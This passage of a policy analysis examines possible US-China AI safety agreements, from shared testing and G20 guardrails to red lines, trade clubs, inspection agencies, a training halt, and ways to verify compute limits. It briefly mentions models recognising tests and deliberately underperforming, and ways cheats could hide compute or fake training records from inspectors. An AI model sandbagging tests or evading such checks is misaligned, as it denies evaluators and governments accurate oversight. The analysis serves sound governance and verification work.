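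A slowdown of several years would use up the whole American lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would take that long, and therefore argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The fear of losing the lead is thus a weak objection to audits, a strong one to a long slowdown by one country, and no objection to a slowdown that binds both, provided each can tell whether the other is complying.

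Comparing developers' release times before and after a safety law would provide better evidence, as would checking whether Chinese progress slows when American progress does. Anthropic's delay is too small a test because its American competitors can keep progressing and Chinese laboratories can learn from them.

### What a rival could learn from safety work

An American laboratory that explains how it makes a model safer may also help a Chinese laboratory make its model more useful. Inside companies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has improved both safety and performance. Safety tests can also reveal secrets, because researchers may need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate whether AI could attack it.

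*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperating on four kinds of safety work would advance the most capable AI, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Kind of work | What could go wrong | How to limit it |
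|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** confirming claims about models or data centres | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a rival plants a flaw that hides cheating | Check only agreed facts and develop the tools in public |
| **Protocols:** shared procedures, such as incident reports | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Write down what every side already knows |
| **Infrastructure:** shared computers and software | A rival uses them to build more capable models | Share testing software that reveals little about national systems |
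| **Evaluations:** tests of what models can do | Methods for bringing out dangerous abilities help a rival to use them | Begin with less sensitive subjects, such as bias |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two. Evaluations are difficult to share because explaining how to get a model's highest score on a hacking test may also show others how to use the model for hacking. In one of their examples, asking a model to "think step by step" made it perform much better on many tasks.

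Their assessment is relevant to Bessent's plan, reported by Reuters, for the two governments to exchange best practices on testing advanced models. Explaining who should test a model and when would teach China only a procedure, but sharing the prompts and software that led a model to break into a network would also give it a hacking method. Both could count as best practices, so American officials would have to decide case by case what to share.

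Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better weapon.

The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI. It thinks American publication might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer. This argument holds only if the research improves models' safety more than their capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues rely on reasoned judgements about this and do not measure it. Researchers could do so by giving a technique to a separate team and testing how much it improves the team's model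 on safety and on other tasks.

American and Chinese academics already share a good deal of research. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign authors. Much of this exchange would continue even if a government refused to cooperate officially.

### Democracies first, or China from the start?

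Some people accept that China must join eventually but want democracies to write the rules first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

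Starting with democracies has practical advantages. Their governments trust one another more, and several already test models together. They could show that a rule works before asking Beijing to accept it, and China would have less chance to weaken the text. Bucknall and colleagues raise a related worry about technical standards. Trade rules require countries to use international standards, and Chinese actors have pushed through telecoms standards that favour them, then enforced them on foreign companies in China. But Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception.

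The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for adding China to an agreement later. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, without China. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help developing countries. China joined the next year. But China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

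Even four years is a long time in AI. About five months after a restricted American model could build complete software exploits, a downloadable Chinese model could too. If a club of democracies spent two years on a rule for releasing model weights, it would have no say over the Chinese weights published in the meantime.

Leaving China out also doesn't guarantee strict or quick rules. The G7's code for developers is voluntary, and the EU, acting alone, took years to pass the AI Act. The summit texts partly support the fear that including China would weaken the rules, since China signed the vague Paris statement but not the more specific Seoul one, though other governments also wanted a broader agenda in Paris.

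In contrast to Amodei's sequence, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition from the start. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training and some research until developers could proceed safely. Such limits would fail if either country stayed out, so inviting China later would make little sense.

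Governments could work with China and with allies at the same time. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and prepare ways to check them. Meanwhile, countries with national AI institutes would work on similar guidelines and the technical skills needed for checking. This is probably the best approach for most subjects, since allies can improve safety tests without China. But rules on releasing the weights of dangerous models would have to include Chinese developers almost from the start.

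### What is China racing towards?

People who argue for an agreement often assume that China wants to build the most powerful AI first. If it doesn't, Western governments may be holding back their own rules out of a mistaken fear that China is racing them.

Chinese leaders do describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China must lead in core AI technologies. Abiri reports that in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military has bought AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

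Some Chinese companies openly say they want to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Government policy puts more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This fits the analyst Kyle Chan's view that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Private investment also looks modest for a country in an all-out race, at $9.3 billion in 2024 against $109 billion in the United States. These figures leave out government money.

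Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of ambition. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and executives at Chinese laboratories name the shortage as a main obstacle. How China divides its chips would be better evidence of its aims than speeches. Gathering them for one enormous training run would suggest a race to the frontier, while continuing to spread them among factories, hospitals and many competing companies would support Chan's account.

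If Chan is right, the case for talking to Beijing is stronger, because a government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories would lose less from a limit on the largest training runs and might accept one more readily. Whatever Beijing intends, a downloadable model from a Chinese company pursuing superintelligence can still help a criminal abroad.

### Chinese objections to Western terms

Chip controls are China's most serious complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, had argued in May for tightening those controls to lengthen the American lead. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. To Beijing, this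 can look like a request to slow down while a rival pulls further ahead. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's proposal for a pause as part of a wider corporate strategy that includes defence work and lobbying.

The United States replies that its lead is itself a source of safety. That won't persuade Beijing, but the two governments can reach some agreements without settling the dispute. In September they agreed on the incident channel while most chip controls were in place. China would have much more reason to demand chips in return for a limit on training than it did for the incident channel.

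China also objects to being left out of groups that set the rules. In 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". The network of AI safety institutes can answer that its members test sensitive abilities together, the kind of work Bucknall and colleagues consider hardest to share with a rival. But that doesn't justify excluding China from everything the institutes do. For example, they could invite Chinese experts to help define a reportable incident without letting them into joint tests of hacking tools.

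Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions for discussing AI with the United States: Washington should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should first prove that its rules bind American companies, including through outside audits of firms such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress considers the first condition a sensible starting point and the second largely met. It reports that the US government has kept some American models off the market for weeks while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, and that an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. But it says the federal framework for reviewing models is secret. China can hardly be expected to trust rules it can't read, and the United States would lose little by publishing them.

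The remaining objection is that safety rules could keep China behind. Chinese officials say every country has an equal right to develop AI, and many poorer countries agree. Scher and colleagues try to address this by keeping current, safe uses of AI available. The effect on China would depend on how governments wrote the limit. Freezing every developer at its present level would preserve the American lead. The US government might object to a common ceiling on the size of training runs, which could narrow that lead because American companies would lose some of the benefit of having more chips and Chinese companies could catch up to the ceiling.

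## What form could a safety agreement take?

Proposals for an international AI safety agreement range from sharing test methods to stopping all large training runs. The milder ones require little from China and could start soon, but they would do almost nothing about regulatory arbitrage. The stronger ones address arbitrage by cutting non-members off from trade or chips, so either China must join or members must be willing to confront it.

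### Shared tests and standards

The least demanding agreement would have governments test AI models in the same way and share the results. The fullest recent proposal from a mainly Chinese group, by Qiao and colleagues, puts this first among five areas for joint work. It would divide responsibility according to who actually controls a model, its interface or the permissions it runs with.

Small differences in testing method can change a result. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a laboratory that makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about the same model. Testing has also become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often recognise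 when they are being tested. A shared standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the checks for whether it is deliberately underperforming.

Each new model would have to be tested once it was released. Any country with a testing institute could take part, and outsiders could use the testing methods for free. Without China, the results would be less complete but still useful. The agreement would reduce fragmentation if regulators accepted one another's results. However, a developer that disliked the results could still release its model from a country with looser rules.

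### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which brings together 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

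- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third could be the hardest for companies to accept. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, doubted that companies would cooperate and said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene.

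The four guardrails don't specify which models they cover or what would happen to a country that refused them. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which may fill some of these gaps. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact would probably be a political promise with no penalty for countries that don't join.

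The G20's main advantage is that its members include the United States, China and almost every other country with a frontier developer. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain in September as an honest broker between them. Beijing may doubt that Britain is neutral, since it is a close American ally and belongs to the network of AI institutes that leaves China out. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

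Burnham has some support. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already asked G20 leaders for a global framework with transparency, human oversight and safeguards against misuse, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. Burnham also took care to call his principles "guardrails", the word Trump uses. But the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from September under the American presidency, has different priorities and opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

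The fourth guardrail may divide the members most. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that is an argument against publishing the weights of powerful models, but China's government encourages publishing them. A text that both sides could sign might have to leave out the question of publishing weights, and would then do little about the models for which China's agreement matters most.

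G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That is almost a year away, which is a long time given how fast dangerous abilities spread to downloadable models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. If the talks fail, Britain could end 2027 without an international agreement or an AI law of its own.

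### Red lines

A red line is an absolute ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI systems. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, up from about 200 and 50 at the launch. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the government adviser Xue Lan and the AI developer Z.ai.

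The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats but gives examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch. Others concern what AI can do, such as copying itself without permission. One would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. While a ban on a use applies when somebody breaks it, a ban on an ability would apply when a model reached a certain test result, so governments would first have to agree on the test. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as acceptable evidence that a model won't cross a line.

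The campaign wants a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body to check compliance. It argues that a treaty would stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules. A treaty would prevent this only among the countries that join, and the campaign proposes no penalty for the rest.

It also points out that smaller countries have made treaties without the great military powers, such as the bans on landmines in 1997 and on nuclear weapons in 2017. Neither is a good template for an agreement on dangerous AI. A landmine ban does some good wherever a country obeys it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so it has not removed any warheads. Similarly, if every country except the United States and China banned the release of dangerous models, the ban would cover very few such models.

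The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, came up independently at all their workshops. This overlap is less striking than it sounds, since the same campaign convened the workshops. The organisers also count the American vice-president, JD Vance, among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his attack on regulation in Paris. With less than a month left, governments are far from agreeing on a treaty and will almost certainly miss the deadline.

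A single red line would be easier to agree on than a full list. The United States and China could each forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that passed an agreed hacking test. The ban would last long enough, perhaps six months, for defenders to repair the flaws the model could exploit. A developer could hardly break the rule in secret, because publishing weights is a public act, and neither government would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The rule would not stop thieves from leaking a model, and it would eventually have to cover developers in other countries as they caught up.

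### How a club puts pressure on outsiders

None of these agreements would give a country with loose rules a reason to tighten them. A club would, because its members follow shared rules and get benefits that outsiders don't. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed one for greenhouse gases, in which members would set a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members.

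Suppose a country gains 6 units a year from loose AI rules because companies move there, and each member of a safety agreement withholds trade worth 2 units a year from that country. If the agreement has three members, the country loses as much as it gains. A fourth member raises the loss to 8 units, so the country would be 2 units a year better off if it joined.

With the same numbers, a small club can fall apart. If one of three members leaves, it gains 6 from loose rules and loses only 4, because only two members remain to punish it. In a club of five, a member that leaves loses 8, so everyone stays. The first few countries are hard to recruit because they can't yet rely on the penalties. Some may join because they fear dangerous AI. Others could sign a promise that takes effect only once enough countries have made it.

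A club also makes arbitrage less attractive to companies. The firm in the earlier example saved 10 a year by moving its engineers from country A to country B, while still earning 100 a year from customers in A. If A refused AI products from every country outside the club, the firm would lose that 100 by moving. This would work even if B never joined, and even if A's rule covered how the firm trains a model or uses it internally, which is hard to regulate through an ordinary rule on sales.

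Nordhaus tested his proposal for a climate club in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without penalties, the only stable outcome was for countries to do very little. Small tariffs were enough to create a large, stable club with a modest carbon price, but a higher carbon price needed higher tariffs. By the same logic, a club that only asked its members to report AI incidents could work with mild penalties, while one that stopped them from training large models would need severe ones.

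China is a much harder case than a small outsider. If it gained 30 from loose rules, the club would need 16 members withholding 2 each to outweigh that gain. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals in response to American tariffs. Nordhaus avoided this problem by assuming that countries would change trade law to forbid retaliation.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought China in

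The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals is the best example of a trade club that China eventually joined. It took effect in January 1989, once at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals had ratified it. This threshold meant that the first members did not have to act alone.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

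The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, let a developing country delay complying with the limits by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. In June 1990 the members gave their fund for such countries $160 million for three years, and agreed to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined.

China did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person, but it wanted to give hundreds of millions of people refrigerators and did not want to pay more for them because of damage that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1989 it called for an international fund, and it joined in June 1991, a year after members agreed to create one. The ban on importing the chemicals from non-members had already been in force for more than a year without persuading China to join, so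 the money probably mattered a great deal. The planned ban on importing products containing the chemicals may have mattered too, because China hoped to export refrigerators.

A fund and a penalty can partly replace each other. If the club in the example above paid a new member 3 a year, then before any penalties, staying out would be worth only 3 more than joining. Two members instead of four could then make joining the better choice by withholding trade worth 4 in total.

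### Why AI is harder than refrigerators

Replacing the ozone-damaging chemicals was fairly cheap because companies found substitutes, but a country that gives up a more powerful AI model may have no equally good substitute. Armies also didn't depend on refrigerant gases for an advantage over their enemies. American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting its own use of the chemicals even if no other country did, but officials now fear that restraint in AI would let China take the lead.

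Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but they can't easily stop an AI model, which crosses a border as a file or as answers sent over the internet. A club of countries, like the EU, would also have little power over a developer that gives its model's weights away.

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like the ozone-damaging chemicals, because they are physical goods and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Withholding chips would be a serious penalty for most countries, but the United States already withholds the best ones from China, so it can't use that threat to get China to join. It could offer to sell China those chips as a reward for joining, much as the ozone fund rewarded China in 1991. Amodei and the Trump administration both want to keep the chip controls, so the United States seems unlikely to make that offer soon.

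Delaying obligations for some countries would also work less well for AI than it did for ozone-depleting chemicals. Letting poorer countries use the chemicals for another ten years did limited harm because they used so little. An AI agreement that gave Chinese developers ten extra years to publish dangerous models would achieve almost nothing. Countries without frontier developers hardly need a delay, because they have no such models to restrict. For them, the equivalent of the ozone fund would be help with testing and affordable access to safe AI.

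### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, contains the fullest plan for an AI club. It proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country oversees its developers well enough. The organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require a country to adopt both measures.

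The plan borrows from bodies that already audit governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can stop airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home country supervises them poorly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers in those countries with more suspicion. China belongs to both bodies, so it doesn't object in principle to international audits of its laws.

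Each country would have to write and enforce rules that met the minimum standard, and failing an audit would trigger the trade limits. Governments could still choose their own laws, and the international body wouldn't need to see any company's model. The plan would protect well against arbitrage by companies that sell products, since a country that attracted them with loose rules would risk losing its certificate. It would also discourage the lax enforcement that Lancieri and colleagues blame on Ireland. The plan covers only civilian AI.

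The import ban looks less practical than it did in 2023. China is spreading AI through its whole economy, so almost every Chinese export will soon involve it. If China failed its audit, members would have to ban most Chinese goods or admit that they wouldn't enforce the ban. A narrower ban on AI services and products that contain an uncertified model would be more credible. It still wouldn't cover models that anyone can download for free, although members could forbid their own companies to build products on them.

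Certification could start without China, and a club of the United States, the EU, Japan and a few others would be large enough to put pressure on most countries. But China might see it as one of the "exclusive small clubs" it already complains about, with trade penalties added. Inviting China to help write the standard would undercut that complaint but could also weaken the standard.

### An inspection agency

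Some proposals would send international inspectors to AI developers. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then supported the idea.

The IAEA compares what countries declare about their nuclear material with what its inspectors find. It can't punish a country that cheats, but it can report the country to the UN Security Council. A similar agreement on AI might require governments to declare every data centre or training run above a certain size, and to let inspectors examine the work and audit the developer's safety measures. OpenAI's leaders suggested inspecting projects above a threshold of ability or of resources such as compute.

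Nuclear inspection has a weakness as a model for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspection but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. These include the United States and China, the countries an AI agency would most need to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because it puts the same duties on all its members, including those two. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

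An AI agency would be of little use if China or the United States stayed out, because each would suspect the other of secretly doing what it had agreed not to do. It would protect against regulatory arbitrage only if members also refused to supply non-members. Most exporters of nuclear fuel and equipment require buyers to accept inspections before a sale, and chip makers could do the same.

### Stopping large training runs

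The most demanding proposal is a halt to AI progress led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it out as a complete treaty with 15 articles. Its limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Free |
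| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the limit, so the treaty would have banned it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building. People could go on using existing models.

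The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, after about two years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what previously took 10^25. A limit on computing alone would therefore become less effective over time, and within some years an ordinary computer might be enough to train a dangerous model.

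A council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, and each could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years if both countries stopped. Other countries would therefore have to join, including Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspection without being a party to the treaty.

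This proposal would protect best against arbitrage. It covers cases where a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and it makes each government responsible for its part. This rule would have covered Chinese companies' model training in South-East Asia. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

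Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence and argue that written limits on the use of force would make abuse less likely. But a treaty normally can't bind a country that never agreed to it, and the right to strike first against a distant threat is heavily disputed. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself, a risk that a country like Brazil would have to accept without a vote.

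Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. They accept that this would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that researchers can make AI safe as they go along, would reasonably prefer a milder agreement.

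The proposal has also become dated. Scher and colleagues warned that once developers had trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, which can be downloaded, may be far less capable than that, but a halt to training would not take it out of circulation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other proposals that would allow only a joint international laboratory to build models above a computing limit. One sets the limit at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24. Research on these models could continue, but the United States and China would have to build them together, which requires more trust than inspecting each other's data centres.

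Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready for their treaty and sketch the steps countries might take toward it. First, American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Next, they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other before large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to this second stage, although the two countries haven't yet made the first-stage promise.

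### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main demands | Need for China | Protection against arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Test new models by a common method and share the results | Helpful | Almost none |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness about risks and outside checks | High: China is in the G20 and could block it | Weak, with no known penalty for outsiders |
| Red lines | Ban a few dangerous uses and abilities | Essential for rules on releasing models | Only among members |
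| Certification | National oversight that passes an international audit | Could start without China, at the risk of a trade conflict | Strong for products, weak for free downloads |
| Inspection agency | Open large data centres and training runs to inspectors | Essential | Good if members refuse to supply outsiders |
| Halt | Stop large training runs and the research behind them | Essential from the start | Strongest, backed by sanctions and force |

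## Could rivals check that each keeps an agreement?

The United States and China could already check whether the other keeps some promises about AI, such as a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Neither could yet check with much confidence whether the other keeps to a limit on training, because most methods for doing so are still designs or small pilots.

### What inspectors would need to know

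| Question | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips exist? | Easiest | Only a few companies can make them |
| Did a model pass its tests before release? | Moderate | Inspectors can repeat the tests, but they need proof that they have the version the company released |
| What are known chips doing? | Hard | A banned model and a permitted one train on the same machines |
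| Where are all the chips? | Hardest | A small data centre looks like any other building |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden computing power the hardest part of checking an agreement, because inspectors can at least switch off a data centre they know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat would look for the weakest check. Excellent records of chip production would therefore achieve little if nobody searched for hidden data centres.

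Most verification plans focus on chips because large training runs need thousands of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early detailed plan. Governments would track who owns each chip, the chips would record traces of their work, and inspectors would compare those traces with each company's account of its training.

### Production and sales records

TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and the supply chain also depends on three companies for fast memory and on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Companies would have to reveal their customers and sales, but nothing about their models.

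Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. TSMC's records don't cover chips made in China, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into its chip factories.

### Satellite images and electricity use

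Satellites can photograph a data centre without permission, and the images expose little beyond its size and cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-analysis software found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

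Even 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. Rivals therefore can't enforce a limit at that level with satellite images alone.

Electricity records can help, because data centres use a lot of power steadily, day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and foreign inspectors would need the local power company's cooperation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

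### On-site inspection

If a government let inspectors into a data centre today, they could count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and look for hidden rooms. They would learn how much computing power the site has but little about how that power is used, and they might also learn about the site's layout and security. Shavit suggests that companies could avoid such visits by sending randomly chosen chips to a neutral place after removing any stored data.

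Recruiting inspectors could be difficult. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Devices that record what chips do

In Shavit's plan, a chip's built-in software would pause at random moments and save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. An inspector could later check whether the fingerprint matched the company's training record. The fingerprint is a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the model, so it exposes very little.

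Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a cheat used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 230 would include at least one of them 90% of the time. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with a 90% chance of success within 30 days of its end, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world has 10 million chips and that all of them keep reliable records. Catching a smaller run, of 10^24 operations, would require about 2,300 inspectors.

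Chips can't yet keep records that a rival government could rely on. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technology for protecting records like these. If new software couldn't fix a flaw, replacing the affected chips would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to record the data that chips exchange or the power they use. Existing data centres could be fitted with these devices, but the host would want proof that the devices contained no spying equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. It doesn't address undeclared computers.

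Power meters alone are a weak check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much extra work an operator could hide from a perfect meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. Because the energy used per operation varies with the type of calculation, the same reading can fit very different amounts of work, and an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The strictest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work under the conditions inspectors had observed, cut the maximum to about 6%.

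Even 6% may be too much. In a data centre able to do 10^26 operations in a few months, it would leave room for a hidden run of 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

Finer measurements may narrow the gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing into a chip, including cases where researchers hid training inside work declared as serving users. But the measurements come from a single H200, and a frontier data centre has many thousands of chips.

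### Re-running part of the training

A company can also show how it trained a model by keeping a record of the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat each one, starting from one saved copy and stopping at the next. If their result is close to the company's copy, that part of the record is probably genuine. They don't expect an exact match, because small hardware errors build up.

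The record contains almost everything a rival would want to steal. Shavit therefore proposes checking it on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The company would bring its record there, and inspectors would learn only whether it passed. They could use the same cluster to test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

Re-running part of a company's training to check its records works in research, but researchers have also produced fake records that passed the original checks. No one has yet found a provably secure version. Even a perfect version would confirm only the training that the company had declared, so inspectors would need another way to rule out a second, secret run.

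Confidential model testing is further along. The website Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the checks were run by code that each side could inspect. Such code can be written to retain only the result, whereas a human inspector can't guarantee to forget the rest. But the three organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration didn't test how well the method would withstand a government trying to cheat.

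### Whistleblowers

Frontier AI development involves many people who could report a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google for Gemini. Inspectors could meet staff regularly in private, show them what their employer had declared and offer rewards for evidence that the declaration was false. Limiting the questions to the agreement would protect most other secrets.

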